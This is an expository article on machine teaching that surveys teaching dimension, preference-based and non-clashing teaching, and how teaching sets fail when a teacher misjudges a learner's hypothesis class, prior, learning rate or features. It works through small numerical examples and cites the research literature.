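# Teaching by example when the learner's inductive bias is unknown or wrongly assumed

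## What a teaching set assumes about the learner

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose training examples that will lead a learner to a rule the teacher already has in mind. Ordinary machine learning works in the other direction, starting from data and looking for a rule that fits. A geologist who picks rock samples for students faces the machine teaching problem, and so does an attacker who sends a spam filter doctored emails to shift its settings.

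Choosing examples well can greatly reduce the number a learner needs. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) compares three ways of locating a cut-off point on a line to within 0.001. With randomly drawn labelled points, a learner needs on the order of 1,000. A learner that chooses which points to have labelled, halving the remaining interval each time, needs about 10. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two points, one just on each side of it, however fine the accuracy required. But a teacher who relies on those two points assumes that the learner is looking for a single cut-off. In practice, teachers often guess what the learner is looking for, and they sometimes guess wrong.

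### Thresholds on the numbers 1 to 10

Let a rule be any assignment of yes or no to each whole number from 1 to 10. The teacher wants the learner to end up with the target rule, "6 or more". Suppose the learner considers only the ten threshold rules, from "1 or more" to "10 or more". These rules are its hypothesis class. Suppose also that the learner is consistent, meaning it always outputs a rule from its class that agrees with every example it has seen. The rules in the class that still agree form its version space, which contains all ten at the start.

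The teacher shows the number 5 with the label no, which rules out the thresholds from 1 to 5 because they all give yes at 5. The teacher then shows 6 with the label yes, which rules out the thresholds from 7 to 10. Only the target remains, so the learner has to output it, and the two labelled numbers are a teaching set for the target. The teaching dimension of this target is 2, because any single example would leave at least five possible rules. Rules at the ends need only one example. For "1 or more", that example is the number 1 with the label yes. The teaching dimension of a whole class is the largest teaching dimension of any target in it, which here is also 2.

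Shinohara and Miyano (1990), in *Teachability in Computational Learning*, and Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, arrived at these definitions independently. Shinohara and Miyano called a teaching set a "key". The measure is still the usual starting point, as in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension* (Liu and Li, 2026).

Both pairs required the examples to work for every consistent learner. Goldman and Kearns did so to prevent collusion. Otherwise, a teacher and a learner could agree beforehand that showing the seventh number means "the seventh rule on our list", and every class would become trivially easy to teach. The requirement also spares the teacher from having to know the learner's algorithm, because when only one rule fits the examples, it makes no difference how the learner would have chosen among several. The teacher must still know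 the hypothesis class and that the learner is consistent. However, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, point out that someone teaching a human generally has no idea what hypotheses that person is considering, and that someone teaching a neural network may not know its architecture, or may not know how to use the architecture to pick examples.

### The same two examples for a learner that considers intervals

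The examples "5, no" and "6, yes" are not enough for a learner whose class consists of the 55 intervals on these numbers, such as "3 to 8", "6 to 10" and "only 4". The class includes the target, since "6 or more" is the same rule here as "6 to 10". But five intervals fit both examples, each starting at 6 and ending anywhere from 6 to 10, and a consistent learner may output any of them. If it outputs "only 6", it is wrong on 7, 8, 9 and 10.

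A third example, 10, yes, repairs this, because the only interval that contains both 6 and 10 but leaves out 5 is the target. The same three examples still teach the threshold learner, for whom the third is merely redundant. This is an instance of a general rule: *a teaching set that is valid for a class stays valid for any smaller class that contains the target.*

Let S be a teaching set for the target in class H, and let H′ be a subset of H that contains the target. Any rule in H′ that agrees with S is also in H, and the target is the only rule in H that agrees with S. So S is also a teaching set for the target in H′.

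A teaching set chosen for a smaller class can fail for a larger one, as the pair 5, no and 6, yes showed. So a teacher who overestimates the size of the learner's class gives unnecessary examples, while one who underestimates it may leave the learner with the wrong rule.

Each example eliminates the wrong rules that disagree with it, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate all the wrong rules. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is the set-cover problem. Finding the smallest set is intractable in general, but a greedy method that always takes the example eliminating the most remaining rules comes within a logarithmic factor of it. The list of rules to eliminate depends on what the teacher assumes about the learner. If "only 6" is missing from that list, the teaching set doesn't have to include an example against it.

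In the example, allowing for more rules than the learner considers required one extra label. Teaching an interval with both ends inside the range, such as "4 to 7", takes four examples (3, no; 4, yes; 7, yes; 8, no), and Goldman and Kearns proved that the corresponding number for boxes in d dimensions is 2 + 2d. A teacher who allows for all 1,024 possible rules on ten numbers has to label every number, because the labels of the others don't determine the label of one left out.

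However, the number of examples needed does not always grow in step with the class. Adding the rule "never yes" to the 55 intervals raises the teaching dimension of the class from 4 to 10. Teaching that rule takes all ten numbers labelled no, since leaving out any number k leaves "only k" possible. The target "6 or more" still takes three examples. Goldman and Kearns found a general form of this effect. If a class is as hard to teach as its size permits, removing one particular rule reduces its teaching dimension to 1. A teacher who wants to know how many more examples caution will require should therefore look at the particular target, since the figure for the class may be badly misleading. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that a teacher who cannot narrow down the class at all may have to label everything, even when each candidate class is easy to teach by itself.

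The rule about larger and smaller classes holds only under certain conditions. The target must lie in the learner's class. If the teacher wants "6 to 8" and the learner considers only thresholds, then labelling 6 "yes" and 9 "no" already contradicts every rule the learner has, and no set of examples will help. The learner must also take the examples at face value. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (Zilles, Lange and colleagues, 2011) studies learners who instead reason about why a helpful teacher picked these examples and not others. If the class contains the rules that accept exactly one or exactly two of five objects, the hardest rule takes four examples to teach to such a learner. Adding the rule that accepts none of the objects lowers that number to two. The larger class is easier to teach because the added rule changes what the learner can infer from the teacher's choices.

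### The parts of a learner model that can be wrong

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner choose one rule over others that fit the examples equally well. Gordon and Desjardins divide it into representational bias, roughly which rules a learner can express, and procedural bias, roughly how it searches among them. A somewhat finer list is more useful for teaching. *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) lists everything a fully informed teacher has: the target, the pool of labelled examples, and the learner's hypothesis class, features, initial beliefs and learning rate. A teacher can be mistaken about any of the last four, which describe the learner.

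**The class and its features.** Features are the aspects of an example that the learner can perceive. Suppose the learner uses thresholds but applies them to the last digit, so that 10 looks like 0. After seeing 5 labeled no and 6 labeled yes, it adopts the rule "last digit 6 or more" and is wrong on 10. Adding 10 labeled yes, which corrected the interval learner, leaves this learner with no consistent rule. The teacher was right that the learner uses thresholds but still had the wrong class, because features help determine which rules a learner can express.

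A teaching set may assume the learner's prior, or its preference among the rules that fit the examples. Given the original two examples, an interval learner that always takes the longest interval that fits gets "6 to 10", while one that takes the shortest gets "only 6". A teacher who knows the preference can use fewer examples, because they don't have to rule out the rules that the learner ranks below the target. *RTD-Conjecture and Concept Classes Induced by Graphs* (2025) defines a teaching set relative to a preference order in this way. A teacher who is wrong about the preference loses the classical definition's guarantee that the examples rule out every rule but the target, whatever the learner prefers.

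**The update rule.** The classical learner permanently discards a rule at the first contradiction. Devidze and colleagues describe a more general learner, which scores every rule, starting from the prior, and multiplies a rule's score by 1 − η whenever an example contradicts it, where η is the learning rate. It then picks a rule at random in proportion to the scores. The classical model is the special case η = 1, where a contradicted rule's score falls to zero. If η is 0.5 and a threshold learner starts with equal scores on its ten rules, each of the nine wrong rules contradicts exactly one of the two examples in the perfect teaching set and keeps half its score. The learner then picks the target with probability 2 in 11, and its expected share of wrong answers falls from 25% to about 23%. The set barely helps this learner, even though the teacher had the class, the features and the prior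 right. If the teacher may repeat the pair, eight rounds (16 examples) bring the expected error below 1%.

Consistency can also fail because the learner makes mistakes when checking a rule against an example. Telle, Håvardstun and Hernandez-Orallo (2026) study this problem in *Teaching and Learning under Deductive Errors*, with people and language models in mind. A learner that permanently eliminates rules may discard the target after one mistaken check. If each check goes wrong one time in ten, the target survives two examples with probability 0.81 and three with probability 0.73, so an extra example added as insurance does some harm. Telle and colleagues also describe a more prudent learner, which counts how many examples each rule seems to fit and picks a rule with the highest count. They show that extra examples never lower this learner's chance of success, provided that the error rates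 are below one half and do not depend on which rule it is checking.

One experiment tested how teaching by example depends on the learner's ability to check examples against the possible rules. The learner was GPT-5-nano, a small language model, and the rules were multiples of 5, 7, 11, 13 or 17, with numbers up to 1,000. The researchers measured the model's error rate on each check by asking it 20 times whether a given number was divisible by a given divisor. They then taught with a single number that exactly one of the five divides, and asked the model 100 times which rule it illustrated. For numbers the model checked reliably, it answered wrongly less than 10% of the time, and often never. For the other numbers, the failure rate was often over 50% and sometimes 100%, though each is a flawless teaching set by the classical definition. The researchers deliberately chose a weak model because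 stronger ones hardly ever err on such checks, so the figures should not be applied to other models. The dependence on the learner's checking is likely to matter for other models too, on tasks they find hard.

### Unknown, wrongly assumed, or different from learner to learner

A teacher can stand in three relations to a learner's bias, and each calls for a different remedy. A small regression example shows how they differ. The learner fits a straight line through the origin by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty of λ times the square of the slope. The penalty pulls the slope towards zero. From a single example (x, y), the learner obtains the slope xy / (x² + λ). If the target slope is 2 and λ = 0, the point (1, 2) teaches it. If λ = 0.5, the same point yields a slope of 1.33, so the teacher has to overshoot and give (1, 3) instead.

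*An Overview of Machine Teaching* notes that if the teacher doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples is guaranteed to produce a slope of exactly 2. But a teacher who knows that λ is unknown can probe for it by asking the learner for a prediction, without revealing the right answer, and working out λ from the reply. If the teacher wrongly assumes λ = 0.5 when it is really 0, the point (1, 3) produces a slope of 3. This case is probably more dangerous, because the teacher has no reason to probe. If a learner with λ = 0 and one with λ = 0.5 are taught together, probing will reveal that they differ, but no common set of examples can teach both exactly. The teacher then has to decide whether to minimise the error of the worst-off learner or the average error.

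Exactness is a strict standard, though. The single point (100, 200) gives one of these learners a slope of 2 and the other a slope of 1.9999, which is close enough for most purposes.

### Two measures of success

Evaluating a teaching set therefore requires both its size (the number of examples in it) and the learner's final error (the share of instances on which the learner's rule disagrees with the target). When several rules survive, one can use the largest error among them or an average. With two examples, the interval learner has five surviving rules. Its worst-case error is 40%, and its expected error is 20% if it is equally likely to pick any of the five.

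Devidze and colleagues turn these into two tests for a teacher with imperfect knowledge who aims for some error ε. The teacher passes the error test if the learner's actual error stays within a constant factor of ε, and the size test if the teaching set is no larger than one a fully informed teacher would use for an error target of the same order. A teacher who stops too early can pass the size test but fail the error test, and one who gives too many examples can do the reverse.

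A rule can also look much harder to teach by one measure than by the other. If the rule "never yes" is added to the intervals, teaching it exactly takes ten examples. Labelling just the five even numbers "no" leaves the learner wrong on at most one number, so the other five examples only remove a possible error of 10%.

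## Teaching sets that depend on a shared preference among hypotheses

The rule "never yes" takes ten examples to teach only because the teacher has to allow for every consistent learner. A teacher who relies on the learner's preference can leave out most of the examples, but the learner may then infer the wrong rule if its preference differs from the one the teacher assumed.

### The empty set and the single-element sets

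Zilles and colleagues illustrate the saving with a small class of rules. Each rule can be written as the set of objects to which it gives yes. With n objects, the class consists of the empty set (the "never yes" rule) and the n sets that contain a single object.

The teacher can teach {3} by labeling object 3 yes, because no other rule fits that example. To teach the empty set to a learner that may pick any rule consistent with the examples, the teacher has to label all n objects no, since leaving out object k would leave {k} possible. The teaching dimension of the class is therefore n, although every rule except the empty set needs only one example.

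Now suppose the learner outputs the empty set whenever that rule fits the examples. Teaching the empty set then takes no examples, because the learner outputs it before seeing any. The other rules still take one example each, because an example such as "3, yes" contradicts the empty set. With a thousand objects, the largest teaching set shrinks from a thousand examples to one.

But suppose the real learner prefers {3} first and the empty set second. If the teacher shows no examples, intending to teach the empty set, this learner will choose {3}. The teaching set "7, yes" still works for {7}, because no other hypothesis fits it. A teacher who knows the learner prefers {3} can teach the empty set with one example, "3, no". A teacher who suspects that the learner has a favourite but can't tell which must again label all n objects to teach the empty set.

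### Three ways to use a preference

A teacher and learner don't have to agree on an order beforehand if both can work it out from the class. In recursive teaching, which Zilles and colleagues introduced, both find the rules with the smallest teaching dimension and set them aside. They then recompute the teaching dimension among the remaining rules only, and repeat until no rules are left. In the class above, the single-element sets are removed first, with one example each. Only the empty set then remains, so it needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension is the size of the largest teaching set used at any stage, which here is 1. In effect, the learner prefers the rules that are removed last.

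A less artificial case is the class of conjunctions, such as "the first switch is off and the second is on", for a panel of m switches. Its classical teaching dimension is 2^m, because the class includes the contradictory rule, which labels every setting "no". Its recursive teaching dimension is 2 for any number of switches. With four switches, writing 1 for on and 0 for off, the teacher can give the positive examples 0100 and 0111, which agree on the first two switches and differ on the others. Four rules fit these examples: "always yes", "first off", "second on", and the target. A learner that prefers the most specific rule chooses the target. A learner that prefers the most general rule chooses "always yes", which is wrong on 12 of the 16 settings. Adding two negative examples, 1100 and 0000, would rule out all three alternatives to the target.

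Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching*, let the order be anything the two parties share, and describe it as the student's bias. Formally it is a strict partial order, which means that preferences never run in a circle and that some pairs of rules may be left unranked. If L′ ≺ L means that the learner prefers L to L′, then

*T teaches L in the class H under ≺ if T is a classical teaching set for L in H with every L′ ≺ L removed.*

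The examples have to eliminate every other rule that the learner doesn't rank below the target, including rules it doesn't compare with the target. If the learner ranks nothing, they have to eliminate all other rules, as in classical teaching. The preference-based teaching dimension is the number of examples that the hardest target needs under the preference order that minimizes this number.

For finite classes this number always equals the recursive teaching dimension, but for infinite classes the two can differ greatly. One such class contains the intervals from 0 to a, for every a from 0 up to but not including 1. A learner that prefers shorter intervals needs only the point a, labelled yes. Without a preference, no finite set of examples is enough, because any point labelled no lies some distance above a and leaves room for a slightly longer interval. Recursive teaching therefore cannot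 start, because no interval is easy enough to set aside first. Gao and colleagues proved that, with a suitable preference order, six examples are enough to teach any half-space (all the points on one side of a flat boundary) in any number of dimensions.

*Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) introduces non-clashing teaching, which does not need a preference order over the rules. The teacher and learner share a table that assigns each rule a set of correctly labelled examples. Two rules clash if each fits the examples assigned to the other, and the only requirement is that no two rules clash.

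Suppose four objects are arranged in a ring and there are four rules, each containing two neighbours: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. Classical teaching needs two examples for each rule, but a non-clashing table needs only one. It can use "1, yes" for {1, 2}, "2, yes" for {2, 3}, "3, yes" for {3, 4} and "4, yes" for {4, 1}. Although "1, yes" also fits {4, 1}, the two rules don't clash because "4, yes" doesn't fit {1, 2}.

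No ranking of the rules could achieve this, because the learner has to choose {1, 2} over {4, 1}, {2, 3} over {1, 2}, {3, 4} over {2, 3} and {4, 1} over {3, 4}, which is a circle. In any ranking, at least one rule has nothing ranked below it, so its teaching set has to eliminate all the others, which takes two examples in this class. *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching* (Mansouri, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that non-clashing teaching amounts to a preference that may change with the version space. It also gives a class for which the classical, preference-based and non-clashing dimensions are 3, 2 and 1, and points out that all these models assume the teacher and learner use the same preference.

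### Which teaching sets survive a wrong preference

*A teaching set is safe under every preference exactly when the target is the only rule in the class that fits it.* If only the target fits, a consistent learner must output it. If some other rule R also fits, a learner that ranks R above the target will output R. So the safe sets are the classical teaching sets, and a teacher who wants complete safety needs as many examples as classical teaching requires for that target. In the class with the empty set, this means one example for {7} and n for the empty set.

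Many mistakes about the learner's preference are harmless even when the teaching set is not classical, because the learner only needs to rank the target above every other rule consistent with the examples. For instance, any learner that ranks the empty set first can be taught it with no examples, even if the teacher is wrong about how the learner orders the n other rules.

A teacher who is sure of only part of the learner's preference order can rely on that part alone. Gao and colleagues proved that a teaching set valid under one order stays valid under any order that adds rankings to it. Suppose there are ten objects, and the teacher is confident that the learner prefers the empty set to {1} through {7} but has no idea about {8}, {9} and {10}. Labelling 8, 9 and 10 "no" is then enough to teach the empty set. As with the earlier result about larger and smaller classes, a teacher who assumes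 too little about the learner needs a few extra examples, but one who assumes too much can leave the learner with the wrong answer. The teacher must still be confident of some rankings, which is harder when the preference is a by-product of an optimiser.

Recursive teaching has its own weakness because the learner derives its order from the class. With the ten thresholds on the numbers 1 to 10, the rules at the two ends are the easiest to teach and are removed first, then the next two, until only "5 or more" and "6 or more" remain. The target "6 or more" therefore needs one example, "5, no", instead of two. But if the learner's class contains only the six thresholds from "5 or more" to "10 or more", the last two rules in its order are "7 or more" and "8 or more". Both fit "5, no", so the learner will prefer either of them to the target. The teacher's overestimate of the class, which would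 be harmless in classical teaching, leaves the learner with the wrong rule. If the learner had kept the teacher's order, the smaller class would have done no harm. The classical pair, "5, no" and "6, yes", works in either case.

Non-clashing teaching is the most vulnerable of the three to a mismatch between teacher and learner. In the ring of four objects, a second table works just as well as the first: it teaches {1, 2} with "2, yes", {2, 3} with "3, yes", and so on. If the teacher uses the first table and the learner the second, the teacher shows "2, yes" to convey {2, 3} and the learner outputs {1, 2}. The same happens with all four rules, and each time the learner is wrong on half the objects. Nothing about the class favours either table, so the teacher and learner must agree on one beforehand.

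Finding a best table is also hard. In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) studied classes in which each rule picks out a point and its immediate neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines. When the class has a rule for every point, two examples per rule are enough. But deciding whether one example per rule is enough is NP-hard for classes built from such rules, so no efficient general method is known. Kirkpatrick and colleagues note that the same question about recursive teaching can be answered in linear time.

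### Private codes and Goldman and Mathias's condition

A table shared by teacher and learner closely resembles the collusion that Goldman and Kearns ruled out by requiring teaching sets to work for every consistent learner. The examples might stop being evidence for the target and become only signals, in which case the number of examples needed would not measure how hard the class is to teach.

Goldman and Mathias proposed a weaker safeguard in 1996, and most later models have adopted it. The teacher must label the examples correctly, and the learner must still output the target if it receives other correctly labeled examples along with the teacher's. In symbols, if T(C) is the teaching set for C, the learner must output C from every set S that contains T(C) and is consistent with C.

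This excludes, for example, an agreement between a teacher and a threshold learner that a number labelled yes stands for the threshold four below it. Under that agreement, "7, yes" means "3 or more" and "8, yes" means "4 or more". If the target is "3 or more" and someone adds the true example "8, yes", the learner has received the signals for two different rules, both of which fit both examples. Whichever rule it outputs, it will be wrong when the other is the target, though it would have been right without the extra example.

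Preference-based teaching and recursive teaching both meet the condition, because further true examples can only eliminate other rules, and the target still ranks above any that remain. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that non-clashing tables are exactly the ones that some learner can use while meeting the condition. If two rules clash, the union of their teaching sets is true of both, and the learner would have to output both. If no two rules clash, the learner can look for a rule that fits all the examples and whose own teaching set is among them, and it will never find more than one. Of all the methods that meet the condition, non-clashing teaching therefore needs the fewest examples for the hardest rule in a class.

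Collusion has no generally accepted definition, and it is debatable whether Goldman and Mathias's condition captures what people mean by it. The table for the ring of four objects has the form "object i stands for rule i", and it passes because those four rules happen not to clash. Zilles and colleagues suggest testing instead whether teaching depends on how anyone numbers the objects or the rules. They also argue that Goldman and Mathias's condition may be too strict for cooperative learners, who could reasonably infer something from what a helpful teacher leaves out.

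The condition does not protect against a wrongly assumed preference. It ensures that more true information won't lead the learner astray, but only for a particular pair of teacher and learner, and it assumes that this learner gets the target right from this teacher's examples. A learner that most prefers the empty set satisfies the condition with its own teacher. So does a learner that most prefers {3}, with a teacher who knows this. But if the first learner's teacher teaches the second learner, that learner outputs {3} when the target is the empty set.

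Adding true examples may not help either. The teacher can label every object except 3 "no", which makes n − 1 true examples, and the learner will still say {3}. The learner's own teacher conveys {3} by showing no examples, so the condition requires the learner to keep {3} as long as the examples are consistent with it. The same condition that stops true examples from moving a learner off the right rule also keeps a learner on a wrong rule until an example contradicts it.

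### A learner that departs from the assumed preference at random

Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, tested in simulation what happens when the learner only partly follows the preference the teacher assumes. Each rule was one or two rectangles on a grid, and each example revealed whether one cell lay inside the target rectangles. The preference was local, meaning it depended on the learner's current rule. When an example contradicted that rule, the learner preferred to keep the same number of rectangles and move as few edges as possible.

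The main teacher in the experiment was interactive, meaning it saw the learner's current rule after every example. This helps most when the learner starts with two rectangles and the target is only one of them. If the surplus rectangle is a strip of 16 cells, the teacher labels a cell near the middle "no", sees which half the learner keeps, and repeats. This removes the strip in about five examples. An oblivious teacher fixes all the examples in advance, so it can't adapt to which half the learner keeps and in the worst case has to label all 16 cells. Chen and colleagues proved that watching the learner doesn't reduce the number of examples needed when the preference is a single fixed ranking known to the teacher.

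The experiments simulated a wrong preference with a learner that followed the assumed preference with probability 1 − ε at each step and otherwise jumped to a random rule that fitted the examples so far. They compared the interactive teacher with the greedy set-cover method, which ignores preferences. Teaching stopped when the learner first reached the target, and each method was scored by the number of examples used, averaged over 50 random pairs of starting rule and target.

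Even at ε = 0.9, when the learner followed the assumed preference in only one step out of ten, the interactive teacher needed far fewer examples than set cover. The number of examples set cover needed did not rise or fall steadily with ε. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the stopping rule, since a learner that jumps between hypotheses more often is also more likely to reach the target by chance.

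They left out the oblivious teacher that relied on the preference because its fixed sequence would generally fail to bring a noisy learner to the target. They add that, in the worst case, no fixed sequence does better than set cover for such a learner. Preference-based teaching sets are also fixed in advance, so this omission is more relevant to them than the interactive teacher's success.

Random departures are also mild errors. Suppose a learner favours the empty set but picks a surviving rule at random one time in ten. With ten objects and no examples, it gets the empty set wrong about 9% of the time, whereas a learner that always prefers {3} gets it wrong every time. The simulation did not include a learner that consistently followed some other preference. Teaching also stopped at the first success, so a learner with ε = 0.9 counted as taught even if other rules still fitted the examples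 and it would probably have switched to one of them at the next step. Other evidence suggests that small errors can be tolerable. Devidze and colleagues found that when the preference is expressed as a probabilistic prior, teaching is less sensitive to errors in the prior than to errors in the learning rate.

Chen and colleagues also tested the method on people. They first asked 215 participants to draw rectangles that fitted some coloured cells, and then to redraw them after the cells changed. When either one or two rectangles would fit both times, participants kept the same number in 81% of trials if the target was a single rectangle, and in 68% if it was two. The assumed preference was therefore roughly right, with many exceptions. In a second study with 200 participants, the interactive teacher needed significantly fewer examples than set cover or random examples, mostly because of its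 large advantage when people started with two rectangles and the target was one. The interface may have contributed to this result. It let participants drag the edges of an existing rectangle, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge could have nudged them towards the small edits that the method assumed.

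## Errors about the learner's prior, learning rate and features

A learner with a fixed ranking of rules keeps its top-ranked rule until an example contradicts it. Many other learners start from a prior and move gradually away from it with each example. A teacher who is wrong about such a learner will usually leave it somewhat wrong. The size of the remaining error and the number of extra examples needed to remove it depend heavily on which part of the learner the teacher has misjudged.

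### Teaching an average to a Bayesian learner

Melo, Guerra and Lopes (2018), in *Interactive Optimal Teaching with Unknown Learners*, worked this out for a learner that estimates the average of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The learner knows how spread out the distribution is. It has a prior guess m at the average and gives that guess the weight of w examples. After seeing a single value x, it moves to

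(w·m + x) / (w + 1),

which is the average of w earlier examples equal to m and one equal to x. (Melo and colleagues use precision, the inverse of variance. Here w is the precision of the prior divided by the precision of one observation.)

A teacher who knows m and w can teach a target t with one example. Setting the formula equal to t and solving for x gives

x = t + w(t − m).

The teacher overshoots the target just enough to cancel the pull of the prior, and any further examples should equal t, which leaves the estimate unchanged. Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*, had already described how to teach Bayesian learners when the teacher knows their prior, and called that knowledge a strong assumption.

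Suppose the teacher has the right w but believes the prior guess is m′. The first example is then t + w(t − m′), and the learner misses the target by w(m − m′)/(w + 1). The teacher thinks the job is done and sends t from then on. Each of these examples dilutes the error without correcting it, so after n examples the error is

w(m − m′) / (w + n).

If the teacher has the right guess m but the wrong weight w′, the same steps give an error of (w − w′)(m − t)/(w + n). With both wrong, it is

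[w(m − t) − w′(m′ − t)] / (w + n).

The prior's pull is w(m − t), the distance of the learner's initial guess m from the target t, multiplied by the guess's weight w. The first example cancels the pull the teacher assumes, leaving any difference between that and the actual pull. Errors in the assumed distance and weight can therefore offset each other, so a teacher who thinks the guess is twice as far off as it is, and has half its actual weight, still teaches the target exactly.

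Suppose the target is 0, both weights are 1, and the teacher assumes the learner's prior guess is 1 when it is really 2. The teacher sends −1, and the learner averages it with 2 to get 0.5. After n examples, the error is 1/(n + 1). The table compares this teacher with four others teaching the same learner. The error listed for random examples is the root-mean-square error when they are drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

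| Teacher | Error after 1 example | After 9 | After 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows that the prior guess is 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assumes that it is 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Only repeats the target | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Assumes that it is −1 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Draws examples at random | 1.12 | 0.36 | 0.10 |

A teacher with a wrong model of the learner can still do better than a teacher with no model. Overshooting the target works better than repeating it whenever the assumed pull is in the right direction and less than twice the true pull. A teacher who isn't sure which side of the target the learner starts on does better by repeating the target.

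Melo and colleagues conclude that machine teaching with a wrong model is similar to random sampling, but this fits an experiment they ran with people better than it fits this learner. After 99 examples, random sampling leaves about ten times the error of the teacher who assumed 1, because the error from random noise shrinks only with the square root of n. Still, a teacher with the wrong model can't teach the target exactly with any finite number of examples, though one would be enough with the right model.

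Every example here carries the same weight, so the teacher can reduce the prior's influence only by giving more examples. In ridge regression, by contrast, a teacher who doesn't know the penalty λ can make its effect negligible with one extreme point, such as (100, 200).

The teacher may also be wrong about the learner's algorithm. Melo and colleagues consider a learner that moves a fraction of the way towards each new example, with fractions that shrink over time (a Robbins–Monro scheme). The Bayesian learner with w = 1 is a special case, with fractions 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A learner that ignores its starting guess and averages the examples uses 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. In the case above, the example −1 takes this learner to −1, and after n examples it is still off by 1/n. It would have learned the target exactly from the first example if the teacher had just repeated the target, so all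 of its error comes from the teacher correcting for a bias it didn't have.

Melo and colleagues proved that the error still converges to zero for every learner of this type they considered, but it can converge slowly. If the fractions are 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on, the error after n examples shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes about a hundred times as many examples. Their remedy is for the teacher to ask the learner for its current estimate between examples.

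### A prior that is wrong by a bounded factor

Devidze and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about wrong priors. Their learner is the one that multiplies a rule's score by 1 − η at each contradiction and picks a rule in proportion to the scores. Its expected error is therefore

(sum of score × error over all rules) / (sum of scores).

*Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014) had reported that the classical model, with its immediate discarding of rules, can be brittle in practice.

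The teacher adds examples until the numerator is at most ε times the target's starting score. Correct examples never contradict the target, so its score never falls, and the denominator is always at least the target's starting score. The expected error is then at most ε, provided the teacher's model is right.

Now suppose the teacher has the wrong prior, but the assumed score of every rule lies between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true one. An example multiplies the true score of a rule and the teacher's estimate of it by the same number. The estimates therefore stay within the same factors, however many examples the learner sees. The true numerator is at most 1/(1 − δ₁) times the teacher's figure for it, and the true denominator is at least 1/(1 + δ₂) times the teacher's figure. Since the teacher stops only once the calculated error is at most ε,

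learner's error ≤ ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁).

If every assumed score is within 50% of the true one, a teacher aiming for 1% ends up with 3% at worst. This bound doesn't depend on the number of rules or examples.

The teaching set also stays small. It is no larger than the set a fully informed teacher would need to reach ε(1 − δ₁)/(1 + δ₂), which here is a third of ε. With η = 0.5, two more examples that contradict a wrong rule divide its score by four, so the extra accuracy takes few extra examples.

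*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) provides some independent support for this. It used examples to teach simulated people when to rely on a classifier's answer rather than their own. Not knowing the learners' prior did not reduce their accuracy.

### A wrong learning rate

No such guarantee holds for the learning rate η. Suppose there are only two rules, the target and a rival that is wrong on every example, and the learner starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the target. The learner's learning rate is actually 0.5, but the teacher assumes it is 0.9.

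Every example contradicts the rival. The teacher calculates that each one divides the odds against the target by ten, so it stops after three examples, when it puts the odds at 0.01 to 1 and the learner's expected error at about 1%. Each example actually only halved the odds, which are now 1.25 to 1 against the target, so the learner's expected error is about 56%.

A wrong prior distorts the odds by the same factor throughout teaching, whereas a wrong learning rate distorts them further with every example. Here each example multiplies the distortion by five, so it reaches 125 after three. The miscalculation is therefore worse when the teacher expects to need more examples. With even starting odds, the teacher stops after two examples and leaves the learner with an error of 20%. With starting odds of 1,000 to 1 against the target, the same teacher stops after five and leaves an error of 97%.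 Devidze and colleagues used two-rule cases like this to prove that, for any error target and any given size of mistake about the rate, some prior leaves the learner with an error of about one half or more.

The examples are fine in this case, but the learner needs ten of them instead of three. According to Devidze and colleagues, a teacher who assumes the wrong learning rate may misjudge which examples are most useful or when to stop. Misjudging when to stop seemed to cause most of the failures in their experiments. They suggest measuring the learner's real progress to decide when to stop.

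Underestimating the learning rate can make the teacher give more examples than necessary. If the true rate is 0.9 and the teacher assumes 0.5, the teacher gives ten examples when three would do, and the learner ends up with an error of about one in a billion. Devidze and colleagues proved that this waste has no general limit either. But an underestimate can't push the error above ε in this model, because the wrong rules lose at least as much score as the teacher calculates and the target keeps all of its own. The stopping condition therefore holds for the real learner too. A teacher who has to guess the rate and cares more about the final error than the number of examples should guess low.

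That advice does not carry over to every learner. Devidze and colleagues mention that *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) made a similar observation about learners that update by gradient steps. But the paper's theorems deal with milder errors, such as learning rates that vary randomly around an average the teacher knows. Its method still requires the teacher to keep the examples below a size that depends on the learning rate, so a teacher who misjudges the rate may choose examples that are too large.

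One simple learner has a single weight v and predicts v·x for an input x. A gradient step with learning rate η on one correctly labelled example multiplies the error in v by 1 − ηx². A teacher who believes the rate is r can choose x² = 1/r, which would remove the error in one step if the belief were right. If the true rate is half of r, each example halves the error, so repeating the example soon brings it close to zero. Underestimating the rate is the dangerous mistake for this learner. If the true rate is three times r, the multiplier is −2, so the learner overshoots and its error doubles with every example until the weight reaches any limit the learner places on it.

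### Missing labels and shifted features

Devidze and colleagues also studied two errors about the task. In one, the teacher has correct labels for only some of the examples in the pool and must choose both the target and the teaching set from those. In the other, the teacher has all the labels but is wrong about the learner's features.

Missing labels can mislead the teacher about how accurate each rule is. Suppose that every estimated error rate is within a of the true one, which is likely for a small a if the labelled part is a large random sample. The learner's error is then at most

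(ε·Qmax + a) / Q(target),

where Qmax is the largest starting score of any rule and Q(target) is the target's. The size of the teaching set is harder to control, because a few unusual examples may do most of the work. Devidze and colleagues illustrate this with a case in which two points near the edge of the data are enough to teach the target, but a teacher who has no labels for those two needs six others.

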